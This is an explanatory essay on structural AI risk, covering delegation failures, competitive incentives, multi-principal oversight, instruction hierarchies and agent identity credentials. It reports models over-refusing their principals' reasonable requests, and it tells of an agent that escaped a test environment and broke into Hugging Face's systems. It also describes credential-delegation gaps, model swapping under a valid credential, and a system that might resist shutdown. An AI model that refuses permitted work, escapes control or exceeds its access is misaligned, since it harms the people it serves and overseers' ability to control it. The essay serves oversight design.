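# Remedies for structural AI risk: repairing delegation or changing incentives

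## Harms without a culprit and the two explanations of them

Structural risk from artificial intelligence (AI) comes from the situation and incentives that several actors share, and would remain if any one of them behaved differently. It differs from two more familiar kinds of AI risk, misuse and accidents. In misuse, a person sets out to do harm with an AI system, for instance by automating fraudulent emails. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. A structural harm can occur without malice or malfunction, so there may be no single actor who could have prevented it by behaving differently.

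People who study such harms explain them in two ways. One explanation is that people and organisations have handed tasks to AI systems without adequate means to understand, instruct and control them together. The other is that competition rewards each actor for a risky choice that leaves all of them, or the public, worse off. The explanation matters because it shapes the remedy. People who blame delegation will want better ways to oversee AI systems, while those who blame competition will want laws, liability and treaties that make risky choices less rewarding.

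### The one-actor test

The idea goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019), an essay by the AI governance researchers Zwetsloot and Dafoe. They argued that discussions of misuse and accidents consider only the last step in a causal chain, either the person who misused the technology or the system that failed. Policy then focuses on punishing the offender or getting the engineer to take more care. Zwetsloot and Dafoe assumed that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same. They suggested that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask what made the slope so steep than what set the snow moving.

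One of their examples, which involves no AI, is the European railway system before the First World War. On a prominent reading of the war's origins, interlocking railway schedules forced states to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. The railways worked as intended, but they may have helped turn defensive decisions into a general war, though historians dispute how much. The AI counterpart concerns nuclear deterrence, where AI could contribute to escalation without taking part in the fighting. Better data processing might let one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, and the fear of losing them could push even a defensively minded government to escalate early in a crisis.

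*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a Google DeepMind paper by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), made the test stricter. It defines a harm as structural if it arises among several people, organisations or AI systems and could not have been prevented by changing only one person's behaviour, one system's alignment (roughly, how well it follows its developer's intent) or one system's safety controls.

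The test's answer is usually a matter of degree. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, treats structure as a perspective on any risk rather than a fixed list of risks, because accidents and misuse can have structural causes too. It therefore makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is "structural". It is more useful to ask how much a particular risk would fall if one actor changed.

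### A crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision software, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected the woman early enough to brake. By their account, engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an oversensitive one would make their car look bad beside competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. Matousek and Bort's Business Insider article, *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*, similarly reported, based on employees and documents, that part of the motive was a demonstration ride for the chief executive planned for about April.

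The official findings, published nine months after the essay, are more complicated. The US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes two separate braking systems. Uber disabled Volvo's factory-fitted emergency brake whenever its own software was driving. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not choose between conflicting commands. Uber's software could also brake, but when it calculated that very hard braking was needed, it held off for one second without alerting the human operator, because Uber worried about false alarms.

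The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and discarded its record of her earlier path each time the label changed. It detected an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact, and the built-in delay took up one of those seconds. The operator, whose job was to take over in an emergency, was streaming a television show on her phone.

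So Zwetsloot and Dafoe's "early enough" is true of the sensors but not of the software that had to act on their data. Their point about pressure is still partly right. In Volvo's simulations, the factory brake avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and left the Volvo brake on, which suggests that the brake had been off as much because of Uber's priorities as because of engineering. In autumn 2017, Uber had also cut the crew of each car from two operators to one, which let it run more test cars.

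Taken as a single event, the crash fails the one-actor test. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and judged that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the collision or make it less severe. But changing one actor would not have removed the risk of another crash like it. The NTSB regarded her distraction as typical of automation complacency, in which people supervising a machine that usually works pay less attention. Uber checked its operators infrequently, yet caught 18 of them breaking its phone rule in under a year. Arizona had no safety-focused process for approving such tests. Even if the operator or Uber had been replaced, the next company would have tested its cars under the same rules and much the same commercial pressure.

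### The delegation explanation

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, approach such harms from computer science. Their subject is human extinction, but their scheme also works at smaller scales. They treat the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done hand the task to one or more systems. Some of these systems are AI agents, which plan and take actions such as sending messages, buying goods or running code. An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Critch and Krueger sort cases by the number of humans and the number of AI systems, always listing the humans first.

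| | One AI system | Several AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| One principal | Single/single: a person with one AI assistant | Single/multi: a company with a fleet of AI agents |
| Several principals | Multi/single: a committee in charge of one system | Multi/multi: rival traders, each with its own algorithm |

An organisation counts as one principal if its members are united enough for a system to treat them as one person. Critch and Krueger argue that successful delegation in every cell depends on three kinds of human capability. Comprehension is the ability to understand how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is the ability to convey to the system what it should do. Control is the ability to keep or regain command of the situation when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting the system down.

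The Tempe crash is easy to describe in these terms. The operator had no signal that the software kept losing track of what it detected. Uber had not designed the software to account for people crossing roads away from crosswalks. Control depended on that one operator, who was not paying attention, and the alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

That failure involved one company and one car, but Critch and Krueger worry more that such cases will come to involve several principals and systems. Once one principal can delegate effectively to a powerful system, outsiders will want a share in controlling it, and its creators may disagree about its use. The creators also stand to gain by selling copies, and rivals have reason to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis, and it means that methods for one principal and one system may be out of date soon after they succeed.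 As a warning, they cite the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which grew out of the trading algorithms of competing firms. They also cite a hopeful precedent, the ban on ozone-destroying chemicals, which governments agreed to 14 years after scientists discovered the damage, without any new technology for joint control. They do not claim to know which precedent AI will follow, but they argue for preparing technical solutions in advance and propose research directions for cases with several principals.

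This account already includes incentives. In one of Critch and Krueger's scenarios, Group A deploys a powerful system that lacks a key ability, and Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies it. The combination becomes unstoppable, and neither group alone is responsible. Critch and Krueger suggest that the groups may have failed to coordinate because each had local reasons to continue with its own product, much as countries continue to emit carbon.

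### The incentive explanation

Carbon emissions are the standard example of an externality, a harm or benefit of someone's choice that falls on others. The emitter keeps the profit but shares the damage with the whole world, so an emitter that weighs only its own gains and losses will emit too much. When several competitors each profit from choices whose harm falls partly on the others, the result can be a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers each decide whether to test a product fully (cautious) or release it early (reckless), and let the numbers stand for how well each does overall.

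| | B is cautious | B is reckless |
|---|---|---|
| A is cautious | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A is reckless | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A does better by being reckless whether B is cautious (5 instead of 3) or reckless (1 instead of 0). B reasons in the same way, so both end with 1 when both could have had 3, even though neither has misunderstood anything. If we apply the one-actor test and persuade A alone to be cautious, A drops to 0, B rises to 5, and a reckless product is still on the market.

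The solution is to change the payoffs. A penalty of more than 2 on every reckless release makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does. A penalty between 1 and 2 makes caution the better reply to a reckless rival, but recklessness is still the better reply to a cautious one, so the likely outcome is one cautious developer and one reckless one.

Whether a real industry has these payoffs is an empirical question. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) accepts that individually reasonable choices can make everyone less safe, but cautions that competition does not always have this effect, because liability, coordination and rewards for reliable products can change the outcome. In the table, for example, if customers' dislike of unreliable products cuts a lone reckless developer's payoff from 5 to 2, neither developer gains by abandoning shared caution. If both start out reckless,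 they may still stay that way, because the first to become cautious loses a point.

The table also omits outsiders. If the harm falls on pedestrians, both developers may be content with recklessness, and a private agreement between them would protect nobody else. Competitive pressure can also damage delegation. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that this pressure can worsen misalignment by encouraging rushed deployment.

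Developers often know about such costs when they choose, and Krueger (2023), one of the delegation scheme's two authors, bases an objection on this in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*. In the discussion under the post, Krueger wrote that "a known side-effect is not an accident." Without regulation, Krueger expects negligent deployment that ignores externalities to be the default for any technology of this sort. Krueger argues that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are selfish enough to accept some risk to everyone for a large personal benefit. On this view, calling the result "misuse" treats these people as villains, while calling it an "accident" excuses them.

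Several readers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah, later first author on the DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. To Shah, "structural" sounded more as if no one in particular had done wrong. His objection is fair, and it also applies to the phrase "harms without a culprit". A comment under *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* offers a finer scale, taken from law, that runs from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to accidents nobody could have expected. Many structural harms probably belong in the middle of that scale. People may deserve blame for them, but removing any one of those people would still leave most of the risk in place.

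### The remedies and what to ask of them

Those who see a delegation failure, a harm that arises because principals cannot adequately understand, instruct or control the systems acting for them, recommend:

- oversight by several principals, who jointly instruct, check or stop an AI system;
- identity and accountability infrastructure, which traces an AI agent's actions to a responsible person or organisation (attribution) and links the agent to a verified legal person (identity binding);
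- a human in the loop, who must approve an action before it takes effect.

Those who see an incentive failure, in which each actor gains from a choice that leaves all of them or outsiders worse off, recommend:

- regulation and standards that bind all competitors at once;
- liability and insurance, which return the cost of harm to those who cause it;
- compute governance, meaning regulation through the chips and data centres that AI needs, together with international agreements whose parties can check on one another.

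The incentive remedies are coordination mechanisms, which change what many actors do at once, usually by changing their payoffs. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that for these to work, the parties must see the problem in roughly the same way, agree on what to forbid, have the technology to detect violations, and have enough political strength to make the threat of punishment believable. The usual obstacle within a country is a regulator short of money and competence, while between countries there is no overarching authority. The two lists of remedies do not divide neatly into technical and political work. Shah and colleagues classify as structural most harms from failed delegation among many people and many systems, and expect structural risks often to require new norms or institutions. They add that techniques for training models towards any chosen target would give regulators a technical measure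 they could require.

Remedies differ in what they change, who must adopt them and what they leave untouched, as the aftermath of the Tempe crash shows. Uber put a second operator back in each car and kept Volvo's emergency brake on. It could take these steps alone, and they improved control over its own cars but left other developers' incentives unchanged. The NTSB asked Arizona to make every developer apply for permission to test, with a plan for managing crashes and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the applications. This rule would change the terms for all competitors in the state, but it required the state to act, and Arizona had not adopted it by November 2019. Even with the rule in place, developers could test in states with looser rules, and a permit would not by itself help an operator notice that the software had mistaken a woman for a vehicle.

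## The case for repairing delegation: oversight by several principals

People who want to repair delegation point out that a company can improve its own oversight, as Uber did after the Tempe crash, without waiting for a government to act. They argue that many harms without a culprit begin with unclear authority or an unchecked handover. Authority is unclear when nobody has decided whose instruction an AI system should follow if two people want different things, or who may stop it. A handover is unchecked when one party passes a task to another and nobody examines what comes back. Replacing any one person or system would not fix either problem.

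But the firms that build and deploy AI agents made the design choices that created the gap, so they can change them. They have a commercial reason to do so, since few customers will pay for an agent that obeys the wrong person. A legislature might take years to act, and it couldn't require methods of oversight until working ones existed.

### Matching the checks to the task

Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, work this idea out in detail. The three Google DeepMind researchers argue that delegating means more than cutting a task into pieces, because whoever delegates also hands over authority and must settle who answers for the result. They describe tasks by eleven characteristics, and three of these do most to determine the checks:

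- Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. Automated tests can check computer code, so the delegator needs little trust in whoever wrote it. Open-ended research needs a trusted worker or expensive review.
- Reversibility is how far someone can undo the effects. A person can delete a draft email but cannot recall a sent one.
- Criticality is how much damage a failure would do.

A company might use an AI agent to handle its suppliers' invoices. Drafting a payment is easy to undo, and a simple program can compare the amount with the original order, so the agent can have standing permission to do it. Releasing the money is harder to undo, so the agent would get permission for only one payment at a time, and a large payment would also need a person's approval. No program can test whether the supplier did good work. Tomašev and colleagues would have the company keep splitting a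 task like judging that work until each piece has a suitable check, though they accept that a person must define success in matters of taste.

The same characteristics determine what happens after a failure. If the failed step is reversible, the system can hand it to another agent automatically. If it is irreversible and critical, the system should stop or call a person. For short, predictable, low-stakes tasks, the checks would take more effort than the task justifies, and the delegator can skip them.

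### How responsibility thins along a chain

Suppose the company's agent A hands the payments to agent B, and B hands the currency conversion to agent C. Tomašev and colleagues use "zone of indifference", a term from the study of human organisations, for the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without scrutiny. This zone is wide for today's AI agents, which comply with a request if it breaks no safety rule. A small misreading at the first handover can therefore pass through all the later ones. If each handover independently had a 95% chance of preserving the company's intent, five handovers would preserve it only 77% of the time. The company may never have heard of C, and each agent can point out that it did what the previous one asked.

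Under the proposed repair, B checks C's work and sends A a signed report, and A then checks both B's work and B's checking. Liability follows the contracts, so A holds B responsible for C's error and B seeks recovery from C. Each agent passes on only the permissions that the next one needs, so C could convert currency but not pay anyone. At set points in the chain, a "liability firebreak" requires an agent either to accept full responsibility for everything further down or to stop and ask the human principal for fresh authority. All of this depends on an identity system that lets people trace an agent to its owner.

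The people who proposed this design see a weakness in it that better engineering would not remove. They warn that in a competitive market, agents may skip expensive checks to win on price or speed. They therefore want "safety floors", which are checks that every competitor must run for tasks such as financial transactions. So the claim that firms can repair delegation without waiting for governments holds for inventing the checks and trying them out, but it is much weaker for keeping them in place once a rival has found that customers prefer the cheaper agent.

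### Ranking conflicting instructions

When a system has several principals rather than one, AI developers must also decide what it should do when they disagree. They usually rank the principals' authority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models, has five levels of authority. From highest to lowest, they are root rules, which nobody can override; OpenAI's system-level rules; instructions from developers who build products on the model; instructions from users; and guidelines that context alone is enough to override. Web pages and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

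The model should first collect every instruction that might apply. It should then drop any that conflicts with a higher-level instruction, has been replaced by a later message at the same level, or looks like a mistake. If a developer tells a homework tutor not to give away answers and a student demands them, the model should follow the developer. If two root rules conflict, the model should default to doing nothing.

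Anthropic's counterpart is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company intends for its model Claude. Anthropic counts itself, the operators who build on its models and end users as Claude's principals.

These rankings sort principals by role, so they do little to resolve conflicts between people who share a role. If two managers give one agent opposite orders, both are users, and under OpenAI's rule the agent follows the later message. The order of the roles also depends partly on incentives. OpenAI gives developers wide latitude over users because it trusts that overly restrictive developers will lose business in an open market.

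A longer ranking could separate the two managers, but models follow long rankings badly. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models 853 tasks with up to 12 levels of privilege. A model passed a task only if it obeyed every instruction that should have prevailed. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed 42.7%. GPT-5.4 passed 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported more than 99% for the earlier GPT-5 on tests with two levels. When the tasks went from 6 levels without conflicts to 12 levels with up to 11 conflicts, accuracy fell by 7 to 24 percentage points, depending on the model. These were leading models of early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The scoring was also harsh, but the conflicts were plain, with no attempt to trick the model.

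*Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) distinguishes three ways a model can fail: it can miss an instruction, misjudge which instruction takes precedence, or reason correctly and then give an answer that does not comply. Overseers who read only the model's reasoning could miss the third failure, because the reasoning would look fine.

In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models with simulated coworkers who disagreed. In one example, a chief executive orders a halt to the development of a new model while an engineer asks to continue. Such conflicts made nearly every model less accurate in carrying out the right instructions. Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 86% to 62%, while the newer GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94% to 87% and GLM-5.3 from 94% to 91%. The drop seems to be shrinking, at least when someone has already decided who outranks whom. Yang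 and colleagues warn against deciding that by seniority alone, which could entrench existing inequalities of power. They want authority to come from explicit rules that outsiders can audit and users can contest.

### Committees that share one system

Equals who share a system need a way to make joint decisions. Critch and Krueger set four objectives for such arrangements. The first is to make joint governance easier while avoiding its dangers. The second is to share control so that developers feel less need to race, and the third is to restrain each member's particular appetite for risk. The fourth is to create bodies mainly to protect public safety worldwide, for instance by ordering the shutdown of dangerous systems. Rival states would be unlikely to accept such a body unless they helped run it.

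The committee first needs privacy from the system it oversees. Suppose a member suspects that the system is pursuing the wrong goals and should be shut down. That member may say nothing if the others might reject the proposal and the system might learn of it and make a later shutdown harder. Besides ordinary security, Critch and Krueger suggest building the system so that its behaviour does not depend on the private discussion, even if it leaks. They worry that nobody would then notice the leaks.

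Instructions from a committee usually leave gaps. A system could fill them by predicting what the members would decide in a longer meeting, but that requires a model of how they deliberate. Such a model tends to intrude on the members' privacy and could make them easier to manipulate.

Some disagreements are about facts. Under Aumann's agreement theorem, which Critch and Krueger cite, two ideal reasoners who start from the same beliefs but see different evidence must reach the same conclusion if their conclusions are common knowledge between them. Scott Aaronson later showed that they can come within a margin ε of each other by exchanging about 1/ε² bits of information, or roughly 100 bits for a margin of 0.1. Rival developers seldom start from the same beliefs, so a committee may have to settle for a plan that its members accept for different reasons. For example, if one member expects a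 system to fail a safety test and another expects it to pass, both can accept a plan to expand the system only if it passes, because each expects to get the result they prefer.

Finally, members can share control over whether the system runs. The simplest version is a program that starts only when several people have entered their passwords. More elaborate versions use cryptography or divide the parts of a trained system among different owners. Critch and Krueger leave open whether a shutdown should need everyone's consent or only one member's. If members stop the system too often, it becomes useless and nobody will want to share it.

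### How many objections should stop an action?

A worked example shows how much depends on that choice. Five overseers review each action of an AI agent. Each misses a bad action 20% of the time and objects to a good one 10% of the time, and their errors are independent. If any one of them can veto, a bad action gets through only when all five miss it, which has a probability of 0.2⁵, or 0.03%. A good action survives only when nobody objects. That has a probability of 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the veto stops 41% of good actions. Under majority rule, a bad action gets through when at least three overseers miss it:

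10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.8%

The same sum with 0.1 and 0.9 in place of 0.2 and 0.8 gives the share of good actions that a majority stops.

| Objections needed to stop an action | Bad actions let through | Good actions stopped |
|---|---|---|
| One of five (single veto) | 0.03% | 41% |
| Two of five | 0.7% | 8.1% |
| Three of five (majority) | 5.8% | 0.9% |
| Five of five (full consensus) | 67% | 0.001% |
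| One overseer working alone | 20% | 10% |

The best rule depends on the stakes and on how common bad actions are. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 actions are bad. Letting two objections stop an action, instead of requiring a majority, then stops about 5 more bad actions and 720 more good ones, or about 140 good actions for each bad one. Letting a single objection stop an action stops another 0.64 bad actions and about 3,250 good ones, or about 5,000 good actions for each bad one. A single veto therefore makes sense where one bad action does more than 5,000 times the damage of one needless stop. Some irreversible and critical actions will meet that standard, but an office agent's emails will not.

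Several overseers give much less protection if they make the same mistakes. Suppose that all five judge as one person would in a quarter of cases and independently in the rest. Each overseer still misses 20% of bad actions and objects to 10% of good ones, so auditing them individually would not reveal the problem. Yet a single veto now lets through 5.0% of bad actions, more than 150 times as many as with full independence, and still stops 33% of good ones. Requiring two objections lets through 5.5% of bad actions and stops 8.6% of good ones. Most of the strict rule's apparent protection therefore depended on the assumption of independence.

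In practice, overseers are likely to make the same mistakes. Critch and Krueger warn of groupthink, in which members bend their beliefs towards the group's. Tomašev and colleagues warn of "cognitive monoculture", in which many agents depend on a few underlying models and fail together. This would apply to AI overseers too. Human overseers have a similar problem if they all read the same summary written by the agent under review.

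A committee can also make each member less careful. If knowing that four others are watching raised each overseer's miss rate from 20% to 40%, a majority vote of the five would let through 32% of bad actions, compared with 20% for one attentive overseer working alone.

### The same trade-off inside AI agents

AI agents that guard one person's interests against another's face a similar tradeoff between granting bad requests and refusing good ones. In *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, Li and Shi (2026) tested 13 models that acted for a principal while talking to someone with opposed interests, such as a buyer who presses a car seller's agent for the lowest acceptable price. They counted an agent as doing harm if it leaked secrets, gave in to pressure, or refused its own principal's reasonable requests. Nine models did harm in at most 20% of cases and three in 54% to 75%, with one in between.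 The worst three rarely leaked anything and failed mostly by refusing, much as a committee does when any member can veto its decisions.

Li and Shi tried a prompt with seven rules of loyalty, and separately trained smaller models to imitate a larger one that had such a prompt. Both methods reduced one kind of error but increased the other, which Li and Shi take as evidence of a structural limit. Results from Yang and colleagues suggest that the limit is not fixed. In tests where models had to guard confidential records while serving authorised users, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 out of 100 for privacy but only 60.4 for usefulness, whereas GLM-5.3 scored 98.1 and 92.9. The tasks differ, so these results do not refute Li and Shi, but they show that one model can be nearly as discreet as another and far more useful.

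Discretion also declined over the conversation, with Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score falling from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. A single test before deployment would therefore have been misleading. When asked to find a meeting time for several people, even the best model failed in a fifth of cases. Yang and colleagues recommend using software outside the model to check who may see which information, though such filters had mixed results in their own trials. Their users were simulated, and real colleagues may be easier or harder to serve.

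### Outsiders and the motive to race

Even a well-designed committee protects only the interests its members bring to it. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), for example, anyone at the company can propose changes to the rules for its models, and staff from several departments approve the final version. The company collects public feedback and has changed many rules in response, but the public has no vote. People who are affected by a model's actions but are neither developers nor users depend on the rules OpenAI chose to write.

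One reply is to seat outsiders on the committee. Critch and Krueger argue that if two groups with different aims govern a system together, public safety counts twice, because a risk to the whole public threatens both groups. Joint oversight works for a catastrophe that would hit everyone, but it does little about harm that falls only on people neither group represents.

Another reply is that oversight by several principals could weaken the incentive to race. Critch and Krueger argue that developers race partly to have a say in how people first use a powerful technology. If a developer could have that say without winning, it would have less reason to hurry. Critch takes competition very seriously. The Future of Life Institute, introducing a podcast interview with him, describes his view that existential risk will most likely come from externalities among competing AI systems and their owners.

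The earlier payoffs for two developers show how large a share of control the loser must receive. A lone reckless developer gets 5 and its cautious rival gets 0, while two cautious developers get 3 each and two reckless ones get 1 each. Suppose they agree in advance that a lone reckless winner will give the other a share of control worth a fraction s of the 5. Being reckless against a cautious rival then yields 5(1 − s), which is less than 3 if s exceeds 40%. Being cautious against a reckless rival yields 5s, which is more than 1 if s exceeds 20%. A share above 40% therefore makes caution the better choice whatever the rival does, without any fine.

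Shared control would then work as a coordination mechanism, but the winner would still rather keep the full 5. Technical controls that prevent the system from running without both developers' approval could help, but they would have to be in place before either developer knew who was ahead. Competition law may also forbid the arrangement, because two companies that can jointly slow down can also jointly raise prices or shut out a third. Critch and Krueger accept that safeguards against such collusion may have to come first.

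## Agent identity and accountability infrastructure

Joint oversight works only if people know which AI agent acted and on whose behalf. A committee cannot stop an agent that it cannot identify, and a company cannot recover a loss from a supplier unless someone can link the agent that caused it to that supplier. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, propose to supply these links through technical systems and shared protocols outside the agents. They compare this to preventing crashes by building traffic lights and roundabouts as well as training drivers. Much AI safety research resembles driver training because it tries to change how a model behaves. Infrastructure has to work for agents from many companies, including some that behave badly.

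### Attribution, interaction and response

Chan and colleagues want this infrastructure to attribute actions to agents and their owners, to shape how agents deal with others, and to help people respond when something goes wrong.

Attribution starts with identity binding, which ties an agent to a person or company. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and disclose it only for a legal investigation, as internet providers do with their customers' details. An agent ID uniquely identifies one running copy of an agent, called an "instance". Each instance needs its own ID because two customers can run the same software with different instructions and tools. If an agent splits a harmful task among several sub-agents, IDs could link all of them to the original agent.

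Certification adds claims that others can verify, such as which tools an agent can use or whether it deletes confidential data after a negotiation. If customers prefer certified agents, developers have a reason to build agents that qualify. But certificates are unreliable if the certifier doesn't check the claims properly. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one. This was probably because untrustworthy sites had more to gain from being certified.

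To shape interactions, a website could give agents a separate entrance from the one people use. If a malicious prompt began to spread from agent to agent, the site could close that entrance and continue to serve people. Chan and colleagues also propose commitment devices, such as escrow, which enforce promises between agents. The two developers in the earlier payoff table could each deposit more than 2 with a neutral party and lose the money if they released recklessly. This would have the same effect as the penalty discussed there. Both would want to sign because each would end with 3 instead of 1. The neutral party must still recognise a reckless release. Agents that cooperate better with one another may also do so at the expense of people outside the agreement.

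Chan and colleagues propose responding to harm with incident reports and rollbacks. Anyone who saw the harm, including other agents, could file a report. Reports matter most for agents that people run on their own computers, because no AI company can see what those agents do. Rollbacks undo an action, as when a bank reverses a fraudulent payment, but they cannot undo an injury. A user who expects a refund may also have less reason to supervise the agent. To counter this, Chan and colleagues suggest charging users a premium or part of the cost, as insurers do.

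### One purchase from approval to revocation

Suppose a user asks a shopping agent to buy a printer for no more than $300. The easiest method is to give the agent the user's password, but then the shop cannot tell the agent from the user, and the agent can do anything the user can. Recent designs replace the password with a credential, a digitally signed permission that other computers can check. This example combines features of several designs.

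The agent first contacts the user's identity provider, the service that manages the user's login. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one procedure in which the provider sends a prompt to the user's phone and issues a credential only after the user approves. It also describes another type of credential that names the user and the agent in separate fields, so the shop can see that an agent is acting for someone. *SentinelAgent* (2026) adds the permitted actions, the purpose in plain language and an expiry time to the credential, and requires every chain of credentials to start with a human user.

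A shopping agent finds a printer for $240 and delegates the payment to a sub-agent. The sub-agent receives its own credential, which contains a digital fingerprint of the shopping agent's credential, so any later change to the shopping agent's credential would break the link. Under *AGENTCAP* (2026), a delegated credential can never grant more permissions than the one it came from. Other rules determine which kinds of agent may delegate to which, and how long the delegation chain may become.

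| | Shopping agent's credential | Payment sub-agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Who grants it | The identity provider, after the user approves | The shopping agent |
| What it permits | Finding and buying one printer | One payment to one named shop |
| Spending limit | $300 | $240 |
| Expiry | End of the day | Ten minutes |

Before taking the money, the shop's system checks the chain from the sub-agent back to the original approval. At each link it verifies the signature, confirms that the permission has not widened and looks for a revocation. It repeats these checks for every request because a credential can become invalid between requests. The shop then logs the payment under the names of the sub-agent, the shopping agent and the user.

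If the user revokes the shopping agent's credential, the sub-agent's credential also stops working, even if the user never knew the sub-agent existed. Revocation prevents further payments, but recovering the $240 would take a rollback.

### How a chain loses the user's limits

Many systems use weaker credentials than these, and the user's limits can be lost when one agent delegates to another. The shopping agent might pass on only a summary, "pay for the printer", that omits the budget. The sub-agent might then pay with a credential that identifies the software running it but not the user. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) calls this the transitive delegation problem. The shop receives a properly authenticated payment that can't be traced to what the user authorised.

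OAuth, a widely used standard that lets one service act for a user on another, can already record who acted for whom in a chain of delegation, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that it does not reduce the permission at each step. Narrowing permissions automatically would also require companies to use a common vocabulary. If one company's credential permits "office purchases" and the next company's permits "create orders", software cannot determine whether the second permission is narrower than the first.

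Even when each delegation correctly narrows an agent's permissions, the chain as a whole can be too permissive. If the shopping agent sends sub-agents to two shops and gives each a limit of $300, neither limit exceeds the original, but together they can spend $600. To prevent this, the system would have to keep a running total, and established credentials don't track what an agent has already done. Permissions that are harmless alone can also be dangerous in combination. For example, an agent that may read confidential documents and send email can send those documents to an outsider. With 20 permissions, there are 190 pairs to consider, as well as larger combinations.

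*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (November 2026) tested defences on a protocol that Google introduced for communication between agents. The experimenters attacked four versions, each with more protection than the last. Two gaps remained. The system did not check whether the meaning of a permission had narrowed, and it did not preserve the origin of an agent's authority when agents shared one authorisation key. Presumably, any agent that holds a shared key can sign as another agent.

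Several rival designs are meant to close such gaps, but each has drawbacks. *InterSAGE* (2026), one of the rivals, compares them. The Agent Identity Protocol re-evaluates its rules at every step, so everyone who receives a credential must run a special rule engine. Designs that extend OAuth fit existing systems better but do not guarantee that permissions keep narrowing along a chain of agents.

### Standards at an early stage

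Companies can check one another's credentials only if they agree on a format. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher et al., 2026) outlined a possible project at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The concept paper covers telling agents from people, granting permissions, linking agents to users, logging actions, and tracking where an agent's data came from. Much of it consists of questions, such as how an agent can prove its authority and how to give it only the permissions it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do.

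The project would start with agents inside organisations, where one employer can control both the agents and the systems they use, and would leave agents from untrusted outside sources until later. This is sensible, but it postpones the case that matters most for structural risk, in which agents with different principals interact and no one is in charge of them all.

Practice is further behind. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August post that draws on public comments about the concept paper, describes people sharing their passwords with agents and developers giving agents long-lasting access keys that work for anyone who steals them. Companies could already issue short-lived, narrow credentials to their own agents, but a shop has little control over its customers' agents and may not recognise them as agents. In October, NIST published design principles in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent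 Identity Management Systems* (2026). Concept papers and blog posts don't require anyone to change what they do.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains many of the internet's technical standards, discussed agents at its November meeting in San Francisco, in its working groups on OAuth and on identifying software across systems. A separate exploratory session dealt with tracing delegation. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes a discussion of how existing standards blur the difference between a piece of software and one running copy of it. If a million people run the same shopping agent, the shop cannot tell from the agent's name which copy made a payment. Flanagan also separates identity from permission. The shop may need proof that someone authorised the payment without needing to know who.

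An agent's credential can also stay valid after the agent itself has changed. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the 'I' in AI?*, note that a common method of identifying software shows which program container is running but not which AI model is inside it. An owner could therefore swap a trusted model for a malicious one and keep the credential. Ramil and colleagues propose adding a fingerprint of the model and ongoing checks on its behaviour.

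### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Credentials work only when an agent presents them, and an agent that has escaped its owner's control may not. In 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) recounts that Hugging Face detected and contained the attack and began to reconstruct what the agent had done. OpenAI separately noticed unusual activity in one of its evaluations. The source of the attack became clear only when the two investigations were connected.

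Hugging Face could see the break-in but had no standard way to identify OpenAI from the attack traffic and ask it to intervene. OpenAI had records of the evaluation, but they did not show the damage. The harm was less structural than it first appeared, because an identifiable company was responsible for it. But until someone traced the agent to OpenAI, which could shut it down, Hugging Face could only defend its own systems.

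### Matching planted content to a vendor's logs

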